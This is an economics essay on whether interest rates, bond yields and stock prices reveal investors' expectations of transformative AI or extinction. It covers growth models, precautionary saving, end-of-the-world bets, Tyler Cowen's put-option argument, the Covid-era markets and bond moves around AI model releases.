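Philip Trammell, in the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. Economists there could measure how quickly people tire of extra horses, but not how much they would pay for antibiotics. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that growth models usually treat new products as larger quantities of old ones. Distinguishing the two also helps with the equity premium puzzle. People may be afraid of risk because they tire quickly of what they can buy this year, yet still save a lot because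 they expect better things to buy later.

In *New goods and asset prices*, Scanlon (2019) distinguished new groups of products from new brands within a group. In the model, growth in the number of product groups raises future marginal utility, so people save more and the safe interest rate falls.

Better versions of existing products have a weaker effect. Nicholas Decker, in the Marginal Revolution post that objected to the Ramsey rule, cites television, which has become cheaper and much better. He argues that if products improve while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future, so people should save more. Suppose, however, that a television that is twice as good is equivalent to two old ones. Each dollar then buys twice as much television. But the buyer also has twice as much already, so additional television adds less satisfaction. With σ at 1 the two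 effects cancel, and with σ below 1 the dollar is worth less than before. The objection therefore depends mainly on AI creating new kinds of products.

Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* estimates how quickly life has improved, using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. The VSL depends on how good life is relative to the utility of an extra dollar. If interest rates show how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls, they can be combined with the VSL to calculate how quickly life has improved. For young American men, this method implies that the utility of life more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, while a standard calculation from consumption gives an increase of 29%.

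Trammell takes the gap partly as a sign that new products have kept marginal utility from falling quickly. But the method assumes that low interest rates reflect a slow fall in marginal utility, so it can't show what made the rates low. Trammell acknowledges that people may instead have been saving in case of a collapse that never came.

New products would have to arrive extremely fast to keep an AI boom from raising real interest rates at all. At 30% annual growth, the number of kinds of product would have to rise almost fourteenfold in ten years. If that number grew by only 15% a year, the real rate would still be 16%, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, who had raised the same objection to the 2023 essay, conceded that new goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the tendency of growth to lower marginal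 utility. The commenter concluded that low rates are still some evidence that most investors don't expect such AI soon.

Another reader of that post suggested that AI might lengthen lives. People who expected to live for several more decades would have a reason to save more to pay for them, whereas extinction risk gives people a reason to save less. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a rise in life expectancy leads workers to cut their consumption by about 0.2% to save for retirement, and the real interest rate falls.

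### Keeping up with the neighbours

Chow and colleagues consider an extreme model of keeping up with the neighbours, in which utility depends entirely on the difference between a person's consumption and the average. A boom that gave everyone the same extra amount would leave these differences unchanged, so nobody would have a reason to save less and the real rate would stay the same.

This result is fragile. Suppose people care about how far their consumption exceeds 90% of the average. When everyone consumes 100, each person's margin is 10, and when everyone consumes 1,000, it is 100. The margin grows as fast as consumption, so growth raises the interest rate just as in the Ramsey rule.

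The result also disappears if people judge their status by the ratio of their consumption to others'. When everyone is ten times richer, getting 1% ahead of the neighbours takes ten times as much extra consumption, so each extra unit adds a tenth as much status as before. The Ramsey rule then holds with σ at 1. Status comparisons could matter more if AI enriched only some people, because the rest would lose status as well as income.

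### Savers who may lose from AI

Average consumption can rise quickly while many savers get poorer. Savers who can't tell whether they will be among the losers have a reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving.

Suppose everyone consumes 100 today. Ten years from now, AI will have raised half the population's consumption to 300 and lowered the other half's to 60. Nobody knows which half they will be in, and nobody can insure against being in the poorer half. The table compares this case with others, keeping ρ at 1%.

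| Consumption in ten years | Average | Ten-year real rate, σ = 1 | Ten-year real rate, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 120 (ordinary growth of 1.8% a year) | 120 | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Everyone has 180 | 180 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Half have 300, half have 60 | 180 | 1.0% | −2.7% |
| Half have 3,000, half have 60 | 1,530 | 2.6% | −2.3% |

With σ at 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth a third as much as it is today to someone who ends up with 300, and 1.67 times as much to someone who ends up with 60. The average is 1, as it would be if consumption had not changed, so the real rate is just the 1% for impatience. That is 1.8 points lower than under ordinary growth, even though average consumption has risen by 80%.

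In the last row, the rate is still below its ordinary level even though the winners become thirty times richer. The value of an extra unit to the winners can't fall below zero however rich they get, while its value to the losers can rise without limit.

For rates to stay low, though, the losers must expect to become poorer than they are now, not just to miss the boom. If half the population reached 3,000 and the other half stayed at 100, the rate would be 7.6% with σ at 1. If only a quarter of people expected to lose, they would have to fear losing about 70% of their consumption.

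Chen's model of a leap in AI that leaves the typical investor a quarter poorer gives a sense of the size of the effect. Chen assumes that marginal utility falls with the fourth power of consumption. With that assumption, a 1% yearly chance of such a leap lowers the safe rate by about 2.1 percentage points. (AI shares would insure these investors only partly, because most of the gains go to private owners whose stakes they can't buy.)

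Chow and colleagues discuss models in which people can't insure their incomes. In the simplest one, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + g/σ − γ, where γ reflects the income risk of whoever most wants to save. Income risk lowers the rate, but an extra point of growth still raises it by as much as before. This argument works if the risk has nothing to do with AI. If AI raises both g and γ, the rate can move either way. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a shock that helps in some outcomes and hurts in others could lower rates.

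*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond investor PIMCO, says AI might lower rates because people who fear losing their jobs could save more as a precaution, and because government finances could improve. It contrasts AI with the technology of the late 1990s, which raised incomes more widely.

How much people fear automation should depend on what they own. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) points out that a household can lose wages to automation and still gain through its claims on capital. Workers who fear automation may save more before it arrives, but those who have lost their jobs may be unable to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites work by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which displacement lowers workers' income and saving, which weakens later investment. Rates could therefore be low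 while workers expect automation and higher after it displaces them.

### Savers who own no shares

In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the economist Caleb Maresca builds a detailed model around workers' fear of automation. In the model, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

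The model divides savers into groups. People who live on their wages and can buy only safe assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their extra saving goes into bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. Economic growth does little to offset this, because most of the gains go to other people.

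A simple example shows what such a result requires. Suppose workers know their consumption will fall from 100 to 60 in ten years, and an equal number of owners know theirs will rise from 100 to 300. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the workers would lend at any rate above −4.1% a year, and the owners would borrow at any rate below 12%. If the two groups can trade freely, the owners borrow from the workers and the rate settles at 6.9%, the same as if everyone had gained equally. The rate stays low only if something stops the owners from borrowing.

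Risk could stop investors from borrowing to buy AI shares, since they may be ruined if the boom fails. But a gap of 20 percentage points between the expected return on shares and the safe rate would tempt many to borrow anyway. Companies that build data centres also need to borrow, and the pension funds that buy bonds can usually buy shares too. For rates to stay near zero, shareholders would have to be very afraid of risk or have trouble borrowing.

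Maresca's model weakens the argument that low rates show investors doubt AI. It also makes a prediction about the equity premium that could help to test it, because low rates together with an ordinary premium would count against its explanation. Nobody can observe the return that investors expect on shares, so the test would have to rely on estimates.

### Gains that go to people who save

AI could lower interest rates even if it made workers better off. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while owners of capital enjoy having wealth as well as spending it. As AI takes over tasks, a larger share of income goes to the owners, who want to save more as they get richer. This extra saving, which economists call a savings glut, lowers the real interest rate. Wages still rise in this model because workers have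 more equipment to work with.

Once the economy has stopped growing, the real rate in the model is:

R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If θ is zero, the rate equals ρ, as the Ramsey rule implies for an economy without growth. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1%.

In Caballero's model, the same economy can settle in a state with little AI capital or in one with a lot. It moves from the first to the second only if investors overestimate the return on AI capital for a time, bid up its price and build a lot of it. Interest rates rise during this boom because the investment requires so much money. If the boom lasts long enough, the new capital survives the later fall in prices, and rates end up lower than they were at the start. If investors lose their optimism too early, the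 economy returns to the state with little AI capital.

A long-term bond's yield would average the high rates of the boom and the low rates that follow. If investors expected short-term rates to average 5% for ten years and 1% for the next twenty, a thirty-year bond would yield about 2.3%, which looks ordinary. Comparing ten-year and thirty-year yields would reveal more than either yield alone.

Caballero's model describes a one-time move to a richer economy, so it is a weaker objection to the claim about explosive growth. While the economy is still growing, the real rate is ρ − θc + g, where c is the owners' consumption and g is its growth rate. This formula keeps the growth term from the Ramsey rule, so at 30% growth the rate would be very high unless the desire for wealth, represented by θc, were strong enough to cancel almost all of that term.

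### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, started from a similar fear of automation but reached the opposite result. In that model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives. AI workers then earn the wages, and each household's share of them depends on how much capital it owned that day. The parameter λ sets how much capital matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets a 10% larger share, and if λ is 4, its share is about 46% larger.

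Growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% when AI arrives, and σ is 1. Maresca took the likely arrival dates from Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users gave a higher chance of an early arrival. These are the interest rates in the first year after households begin to expect AI:

| Source of arrival dates | One-year rate, no race (λ = 0) | One-year rate, race (λ = 1) | Thirty-year rate, no race | Thirty-year rate, race |
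|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Most of the effect comes from having a race at all. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only about two percentage points to the one-year rate with the Metaculus dates, and one with Cotra's.

Interest rates rise even though everyone is trying to save more, because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI wages. A household that lends money gives up capital that could have won it a larger share, so it wants a high interest rate in return. Meanwhile, all the saving produces so much capital that the return on capital falls. Because every household saves more, none of them gains a larger share, and Maresca compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

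Households in the model start by saving around 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they would use up some of their capital in the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later. Real households have rent to pay and couldn't save nearly that much, so the true effect on rates would probably be much smaller. Maresca also holds the total amount of AI labour fixed. If people could use their savings to build more AI workers, one household could gain without another losing.

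Whether interest rates rise or fall depends on whether bonds help savers compete for AI wages. If bondholders could swap their bonds for shares just before AI arrived, or if wealth of any kind gave a claim on AI wages, bonds would be as useful as capital in that competition, and the extra saving would push rates down.

Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks. Their predicted interest rates run from near zero to 16%. Workers in both papers expect to lose their wages, and much of the difference in rates comes from what they can buy with their savings. Inferring expectations of automation from interest rates therefore requires knowing who sets bond prices and what else those people can invest in.

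### Planning for the futures in which people survive

Chow and colleagues point out that extinction risk would still raise real rates even if either objection cancelled the whole effect of growth, because new products and status would be worthless to the dead. The models of fearful workers and wealthy savers also leave the effect of extinction risk in place, since they change only how much a payment is worth to someone who survives. In the table of winners and losers, a 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add 2.2 percentage points to every rate.

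Other fears could still offset the increase. If half the survivors will have 300 and half will have 60, a 20% chance of extinction raises the ten-year rate from 1.0% to 3.2% with σ at 1, compared with 2.8% under ordinary growth and no danger. The rate could therefore look almost normal even if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make half of them much poorer. With Chen's numbers, the two effects cancel when about two-thirds of the leaps in AI are fatal.

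Another objection is that the risk of extinction wouldn't move interest rates, because sensible people would save as much as before. Money is useless after extinction, so on this view they should plan for the futures in which they survive. Similarly, a card player who can win only by drawing an ace should play as if the ace is coming, because nothing else they do will matter.

This works for choosing between two assets that pay on the same date, but not for choosing between spending and saving, because people enjoy what they spend this year whether or not the world ends next year. Some might instead spend the money on trying to prevent the disaster, which would also raise interest rates because they couldn't lend that money.

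The objection is more convincing as a description of how people behave. Take someone with $2 million to spend over 40 years, no impatience, a σ of 1 and an interest rate of 0%. They would spend $50,000 a year. If they learned that there was a 20% chance of the world ending in ten years, their best plan would be to spend about $58,800 a year until then, an increase of 18%, and $47,100 a year afterwards if the world survived. But switching plans would benefit them only as much as having 0.5% more to spend every year, and plenty of people wouldn't bother to switch.

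How much extinction risk raises interest rates depends on why people barely respond to it. People who dislike uneven spending would change their plans only a little, but a higher interest rate would also do little to change them back. These two effects cancel, which is why σ doesn't appear in the extinction term of the Ramsey rule. People who ignore the risk, by contrast, would lend more if rates rose even slightly. If they control most of the money, rates will rise by much less than 2.2 points unless the few who notice the risk can borrow or bet on a very large scale.

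## Whether anyone can profit from being right

The few people who take the danger from AI seriously will bet on it only if they can profit from being right. Nobody can collect after extinction, so a useful trade has to pay out earlier, either at the start, as a loan does for the borrower, or when other investors become alarmed and prices move.

### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $100 now, and the believer must repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. If everyone dies, the believer has had $100 to spend and repays nothing. If humanity survives, the believer has borrowed at 7.2% a year, the rate at which money doubles in ten years.

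Any loan works the same way, because a bank can't collect after extinction either. Someone who borrowed $100 at 5% a year would owe $163 after ten years. Anyone who can borrow at that rate should therefore refuse the bet, even if they are certain the world is about to end. Spending savings that would have earned 3% a year is cheaper still, because spending $100 now means having $134 less in ten years.

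The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Caplan sets out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan would also win, but could not collect, if someone deliberately used an AI to destroy the world.

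Money that doubles in thirteen years grows by about 5.5% a year. Caplan calls the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level, since otherwise an ordinary investment would have done as well. He would also have been happy to include every other way the world could end at the same odds, since he would lose his winnings whatever the cause.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second deal on the same terms. Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Because that is less than four years away, he is paying at least 19% a year in real interest, closer to a credit card rate than a mortgage rate. Caplan notes that someone who expects AI to kill everyone should find the bet more attractive in 2026 than in 2017, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But the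 believer now pays much more to borrow, so the bet makes sense mainly as a public statement of belief.

Critics of prepaid bets object that neither side has a good reason to make one. A believer who is right may have little time to enjoy the money. The sceptic is lending without security to someone who doesn't expect to need any savings in 2030. The believer could reassure the sceptic by setting aside the full $200, but would then have locked up twice what the sceptic had paid them. Giving the believer an extra year after the deadline to earn the money would help a little, but the sceptic would still have to trust them. These problems are minor for a $100 bet but would be serious if the stake were $1 million.

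Another proposal is to bet on laws that would make survival more likely. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the US government halts the construction of AI data centres. A believer puts the chance of a halt at 20%, and the chance of survival at 90% with a halt and 50% without one. The chance of both a halt and survival is 18%, and the overall chance of survival is 58%. A dollar paid only if there is a halt is therefore worth 18/58, or 31%, of a dollar paid for certain. A believer who would otherwise save the money should pay up to 31 cents for the contract, before interest, even though they put the chance of a halt at only 20%.

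Such bets can pay people who are right about the danger, but they would make the price harder to interpret, because a price of 31 cents would overstate the chance of a halt. They also reward anyone on the other side who blocks the law. And if the believer wants the winnings to fund safety research, the money may be less useful after a sweeping law has passed than while the outcome is still closely contested.

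People who expect explosive growth can make a simpler bet, because both sides will be alive to settle it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others made in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%.

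That calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the boom comes. Someone who expected to be twice as rich in a boom, and therefore to value each dollar half as much, would need a 33% chance to break even. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by sending any winnings to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks. The bettors made no deposits and rely on one another's reputations, so no money is tied up for seven years. Few strangers could make a bet that large without deposits.

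### Borrowing against the end of the world

Caplan has never met anyone worried about AI who says they are borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks such people obviously would if they took their own view seriously. How much they should borrow depends on how sure they are. The earlier saver with $2 million should spend only 18% more if there is a 20% chance of extinction in ten years. If the chance is 90%, by the same calculation, they should roughly triple their spending for the first decade, from $50,000 a year to $153,800, which leaves $15,400 a year afterwards if the world survives.

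So Caplan's argument is strong only against people who are almost certain that humanity will soon go extinct. Many worried people put the risk at 10% or 20%, and the argument is weak against them because their best plan looks much like everyone else's.

Borrowers also can't easily get the loan they would want, with no payments due until after the expected date of the disaster, because few lenders offer one without security. The nearest thing available to most people is a thirty-year mortgage. On $300,000 at 6%, the borrower pays about $1,800 a month, or $216,000 over the first ten years. If the world then ended, they would escape the remaining debt of $251,000, but their payments would already add up to most of what they borrowed.

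Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing for charity instead, a strategy they call impatient philanthropy. A donor who thinks the market underestimates the danger can borrow cheaply, or stop saving, and pay for AI safety research now. The donor doesn't need other investors to ever agree, and the research may make the disaster less likely. Charities with large endowments can do the same without borrowing, by spending their endowments faster.

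### Betting that real rates will rise

For people who think the market is wrong, Chow and colleagues also recommend betting against long-term government bonds. To sell a bond short, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys an identical one to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, the trader keeps the difference.

A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when yields rise by one point. Chow and colleagues estimated that if yields rose three points, a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose 60%, and a fund making a triple-leveraged bet against bonds with a duration of 18 years would gain 162%. They calculated that the same rise would take about $2 trillion off the value of all privately held Treasuries, which total $17 trillion and have a duration of about four years. Counting only bonds that mature in more than ten years, they put the money available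 to traders at $1 trillion.

These estimates are rough because a bond loses less value with each further rise in its yield. A bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would lose about 44% of its value, not 60%, if its yield rose from 2% to 5%. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that a full calculation would need to allow for this.

Some readers thought a 162% gain was too small even if the trade worked. If rates took ten years to rise, it would amount to about 10% a year, much like the past return on shares. One reader noted that the triple-sized fund had lost about 85% of its value over the previous decade. With an even chance of either result, the average gain would be 38.5% over ten years, or 3.3% a year. Another reader pointed out that the whole 162% could arrive in a single year if investors changed their minds quickly. The trade therefore appeals only to someone who has a view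 on when investors will change their minds, as well as on AI.

A deeper objection is that investors who correctly predict transformative AI would gain nothing useful from being right. If an asset paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, its owner would know on the last day before the arrival that the money would be worthless to them, because they would soon be either dead or too rich to care. Nobody would buy the asset that day, so nobody should buy it the day before in the hope of reselling it, and so on back to the present. Investors who expect transformative AI can therefore only spend more of what they already have. Even a billionaire's extra spending is tiny compared with the world's saving, which is at least a quarter of world output each year. On this view, rates would rise only if tens of millions of people saved less, so they would reflect what well-off consumers expect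 rather than what the best-informed investors think.

The same reasoning applies to the bonds the trader wants to sell short, since whoever owns a thirty-year bond when the world ends will get nothing for it. If bondholders thought this through, they would refuse to pay today's prices. The objection therefore explains low rates only if most bondholders don't expect transformative AI and won't come to expect it in time.

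It also exaggerates how quickly a boom would make money useless, since even five years of 30% growth would leave a dollar with about a quarter of its value. AI may cause faster growth, or wars and terrorism, some years before it either kills everyone or makes everyone rich. Rates could rise during those years, and traders who had bet on this would have time to spend their winnings.

Sceptics of this reply point out that traders normally profit from foresight when an event happens, everyone agrees that it happened, and prices settle where the trader expected. Extinction never produces that agreement, so the trader needs most of the market to agree several years beforehand that everyone will soon be dead, and people rarely agree about anything that far ahead. Professional investors also have little to gain from such a bet, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

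The disagreement is partly about how likely other investors are to come to agree with the trader before extinction. Suppose the short position costs 1% of the bond's value each year to maintain, and the trader expects extinction in ten years. If other investors come to agree in time, the bond falls by 44%. If they don't, the trader has lost 10%. The bet makes money on average only if the chance that they come to agree is above about 23%. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy visibly for years before extinction could easily put the chance higher than that, but someone who expects a sudden takeover by a secretive AI could not.

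Chow and colleagues also give an answer that doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Selling a borrowed bond brings in cash today, and if the world ends, the seller never has to return the bond. A small trader can't spend that cash, because a broker normally holds it as security and asks for more. But a government or a large company can sell its own long-term bonds and spend what it raises. If the people who run such institutions came to expect the world to end soon, their borrowing could move interest rates.

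### Tyler Cowen's challenge

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put that lets its owner sell at 60 costs 0.5. If the index is at 40 when the year ends, the owner can buy at 40 and sell at 60, for a payoff of 20, or forty times the cost of the option. If the index stays above 60, the put expires worthless. Traders call such an option far out of the money, because the index has to fall a long way before the option pays anything. The owner cannot lose more than the option cost, whereas a short seller's losses grow as the price rises.

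The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked why people who fear AI don't bet against the stock market. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten excuses that he considers wrong, among them that the world might end too suddenly to collect, that nobody knows the date, and that Nvidia shares earn more. He advises worried people to keep buying puts with a small part of their wealth. He thinks the bet can pay off once people recognise that doom might be coming, well before it arrives. He also treats share prices as a test of pessimistic forecasts, and thinks the prices "basically offer zero support" for such forecasts.

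The argument resumed in August 2026, when the science writer Tom Chivers replied that AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. If it killed everyone, which he thought unlikely, the bet would be pointless. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* answers that people can keep most of their money in shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts as a kind of insurance. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to include a period of great alarm during which the puts would pay off.

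At the prices in the example, $5,000 would buy puts that pay $200,000 if the index falls to 40. Someone who bought them every year and saw the crash only in the eighth would have spent $40,000 and still come out well ahead. The purchase breaks even when the yearly chance of such a crash is 2.5%. This supports Cowen's point that a buyer doesn't need to know the date.

A series of one-year puts covers only fast crashes, however. If the index fell by 25% two years in a row, shareholders would lose 44% and the puts would pay nothing. Other products for betting on turmoil are expensive to hold. One fund that gains when share prices become more volatile lost about 90% of its value over roughly five years, and the Covid crash only brought it back to its level from about three and a half years earlier. Puts also tend to cost more than they pay out on average, for the same reason that fire insurance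 does.

Another reply to Cowen is that there may be no period of alarm. One critic on Twitter wrote that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen points out that this critic is a human who is already worried. He finds it odd that someone who claims to see the danger coming would assume that cyberattacks and other incidents won't alert anybody else. He also responds to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about global problems and, by Cowen's account, isn't sure which shares to bet against or when. Cowen replies that if the choice of shares matters so much, the risk can't be very widespread. He adds that mounting evidence of a calamity within ten years justifies buying some puts even without a date.

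In October 2024, Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* that people who think markets won't fall at all in advance are "predicting that their own ideas will not spread any further", because otherwise some investors would be persuaded and sell. He also asked why the present evidence convinces these people if twenty more years of evidence won't convince anyone else.

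That argument works against anyone who relies entirely on a secret takeover. But investors could believe AI is dangerous and still bid up shares, because the evidence that makes AI look dangerous often makes it look profitable too. Suppose that after a new model is released, everyone expects company profits to be 50% higher than they had thought if humanity survives, and sees a 10% chance of extinction. Leaving interest rates aside, shares should now be worth 0.9 × 1.5, or 135% of their earlier price. Puts bought by people worried about extinction would expire worthless, even though the whole market had come to share their worry.

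Some people worried about AI safety invest in roughly this way. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that their financial advice to him is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend large purchases of call options on share indexes, which pay if the market rises sharply. Yglesias reasons that they expect a transformative technology with some chance of extinction, and that only the transformation matters much to an investor. He therefore sees the belief that AI is a bubble as the opposite of their position, though he finds it a little embarrassing that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) makes a similar argument, reposting an earlier reply to Cowen titled "The end times portfolio is long".

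Which trade pays therefore depends on what happens before the end, if there is one.

| What happens | Shares | Puts on shares | Bet on higher real rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes visible disasters and shares crash | Lose | Win | May lose, if frightened investors buy safe bonds |
| AI boom, and people survive | Probably win | Lose what they cost | Win |
| AI boom, then sudden extinction | Win until the end | Lose what they cost | Win if the boom lasts long enough |
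| Sudden extinction without a boom | Nothing to collect | Nothing to collect | Nothing to collect |

Cowen is right that someone who expects the first row should own puts, and that few worried people seem to. But if someone expects the third row, not owning puts is poor evidence that they are insincere. Cowen also says a buyer who spends $5,000 on puts and dies suddenly has lost no consumption, because the money came out of savings. But someone who expected to die soon might have preferred to spend that $5,000 on a holiday.

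### Whether believers have enough money to move prices

Even if a good trade exists and some investors want to make it, they need enough capital to change the price. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. If people with 2% of the wealth thought the thirty-year real yield should be three percentage points higher, that average would rise by 0.06 points, or six basis points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily noise.

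If believers borrowed enough to place bets worth ten times their own money, they would move the yield by 60 basis points. But they would lose everything if the price of the bonds they had sold short rose by 10%, which for a twenty-year bond takes a fall in yields of only about half a percentage point. Chow and colleagues warn of this danger, since a trader who is right about 2035 can still run out of money in 2027. Professional traders' clients may also withdraw their money after losses.

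The largest bondholders have little reason to trade on a forecast of extinction. Pension funds buy long-term bonds because they owe pensions for decades, and regulation often pushes them to do so. A pension manager who privately expected the world to end in 2040 would still have to provide for pensions due in 2045. Hedge funds are freer, but they buy bonds mostly because they expect the price to be higher next month or next year.

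In the discussion of the 2023 essay, one investor who expected transformative AI soon guessed that people investing on that belief controlled less than $1 trillion. Most of them bought shares in chip makers and AI companies, which offered higher returns than a bet on interest rates and needed less capital. Their money would affect share prices before interest rates, and even there a much larger group of investors was ready to sell if prices rose far. The investor compared this to betting on the 2020 US presidential election, when well-informed bettors won a lot of money but could not correct prices quickly because others kept backing the losing side.

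Chow and colleagues objected that markets don't work by majority vote, since prices can jump with hardly any trading if everyone learns the same news. They also said that government bond markets are far larger than election markets, some of which cap each trader's stake, and that easy profits in bond markets are very hard to find. Their point about price jumps holds for most news, but it assumes that investors agree on what the news means. When they disagree about something that decades of data can't settle, each side can keep trading against the other.

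Some readers went further and doubted that the price reflected any views about transformative AI. They suspected that a search of trading firms' messages and spreadsheets in January 2023 would have found no estimate of its probability. That was plausible then, but it is less so now that central bankers have debated what AI will do to interest rates and Anthropic has warned every buyer of its shares about existential risk. Still, adding half a percentage point to a growth forecast because of AI doesn't mean a trader has considered growth of 30%.

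In most markets, traders who are right gain influence over time because they get richer and others copy them. Early investors in AI shares, for example, now have much more money to bet with. People who expect extinction can't gain influence this way, because if their forecast comes true, nobody will be left to reward them.

### The market in early 2020

The Covid pandemic is the most cited recent case of investors reacting late to a catastrophe. Some acted early, and from about January 20, 2020, shares in companies with close ties to China did noticeably worse than others. But the wider market didn't begin its steep fall until the last week of February, when the virus had already reached many countries.

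One person who bought puts before the crash saw them rise to 50 times their cost. The position then lost 80% of that value because central banks and governments responded faster and on a larger scale than the buyer expected, but it still ended at about ten times the original stake. Cowen recommends roughly this trade, and it worked because frightened investors sold shares while the buyer still had time to collect.

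The case also shows that it is hard to turn a correct forecast of a disaster into a correct forecast of interest rates. Someone who foresaw the pandemic in January 2020 could have bought put options expecting only that investors would become fearful, but to forecast interest rates they would also have had to predict emergency action by the Federal Reserve, a rapid recovery in share prices and, later, very high inflation. Critics of the bond trade think that AI would confuse traders at least as much.

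The market may not have made a foolish mistake. Morningstar argued that investors in February 2020 were "wrong, but rationally wrong", because researchers warn of dozens of dangers every year that never materialise or barely affect markets, such as Ebola reaching the United States. If one warning in ten is real and a real one justifies a 30% fall, prices should drop by 3% at each warning, and investors will look complacent whenever the danger turns out to be real. People who claim to have seen Covid coming were not always ahead of the market. A later search of one online forum with a reputation for foresight found that its discussion of Covid took off about a week after the market began to fall.

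Econlib argued that even if markets underreacted to Covid, they might overreact to the next virus, so knowing about the error wouldn't help anyone trade. On this view, the efficient market hypothesis remains useful as long as nobody can predict whether markets will overreact or underreact.

The pandemic is a mixed precedent for AI. Pandemics were a familiar risk with a long history, and investors still waited until the evidence was overwhelming. If they need as much evidence about AI, they may get it too late or never. Yet their error about the pandemic lasted only about six weeks, so buyers of puts paid for a short wait. A comparable error about AI might last ten years, and a trader would have to keep renewing the bet.

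### Efficient markets that omit a danger

Caplan's bets are loans between two people, so they assume almost nothing about how markets work. Cowen makes two claims, and the second assumes more than the first. His advice to buy puts assumes only that shares would fall when enough people became afraid, and he says explicitly that it doesn't need a strong version of market efficiency. But treating share prices as a test of pessimists' forecasts assumes that prices already reflect any danger worth worrying about. Prices can reflect the risk of a visible disaster that hurts profits, but the risk of sudden extinction would lower them only slightly, and rising profits could hide the whole effect.

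Chow and colleagues think that someone who expects transformative AI but refuses to bet on higher rates must hold two unusual opinions, that AI will kill everyone with almost no warning and that markets are bad at absorbing information. The second isn't necessary, because under Fama's 1991 version of the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect information only as far as somebody can profit by acting on it. If nobody can profit from foreseeing a sudden extinction, efficient prices will mostly leave out that risk. So someone can trust markets on nearly everything else and still learn very little from them about it.

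People who expect years of explosive growth first cannot use this defence. They could profit from rising rates during the boom, and bond traders would have every reason to anticipate it. If they are right about the boom, and if such growth does raise real rates, long-term bonds are badly overpriced. They may reply that people who share their view have too little capital or have put it into AI shares. In either case, they concede that the bond market is inefficient on this question and that traders who could survive the early losses would have a good chance of profiting.

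## What bond yields did around AI model releases

If expecting transformative AI raises real interest rates, then a new model that brings such AI closer should make bond yields rise. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 release dates and found that yields fell instead. Andrews had thought they might find investors expecting faster growth, and called the result "very, very surprising", according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (The article mistakenly says that bond prices fell.)

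In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first examined bond yields around 15 AI model releases from 2023 and 2024. In September 2025, they interpreted the fall in yields as a sign that investors expected slower consumption growth, or saw a lower chance of extinction or unlimited plenty. The July 2026 version covers twice as many dates, and in it they present that interpretation as one of several.

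### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They included only major updates to each developer's main series of models. The releases run from ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025.

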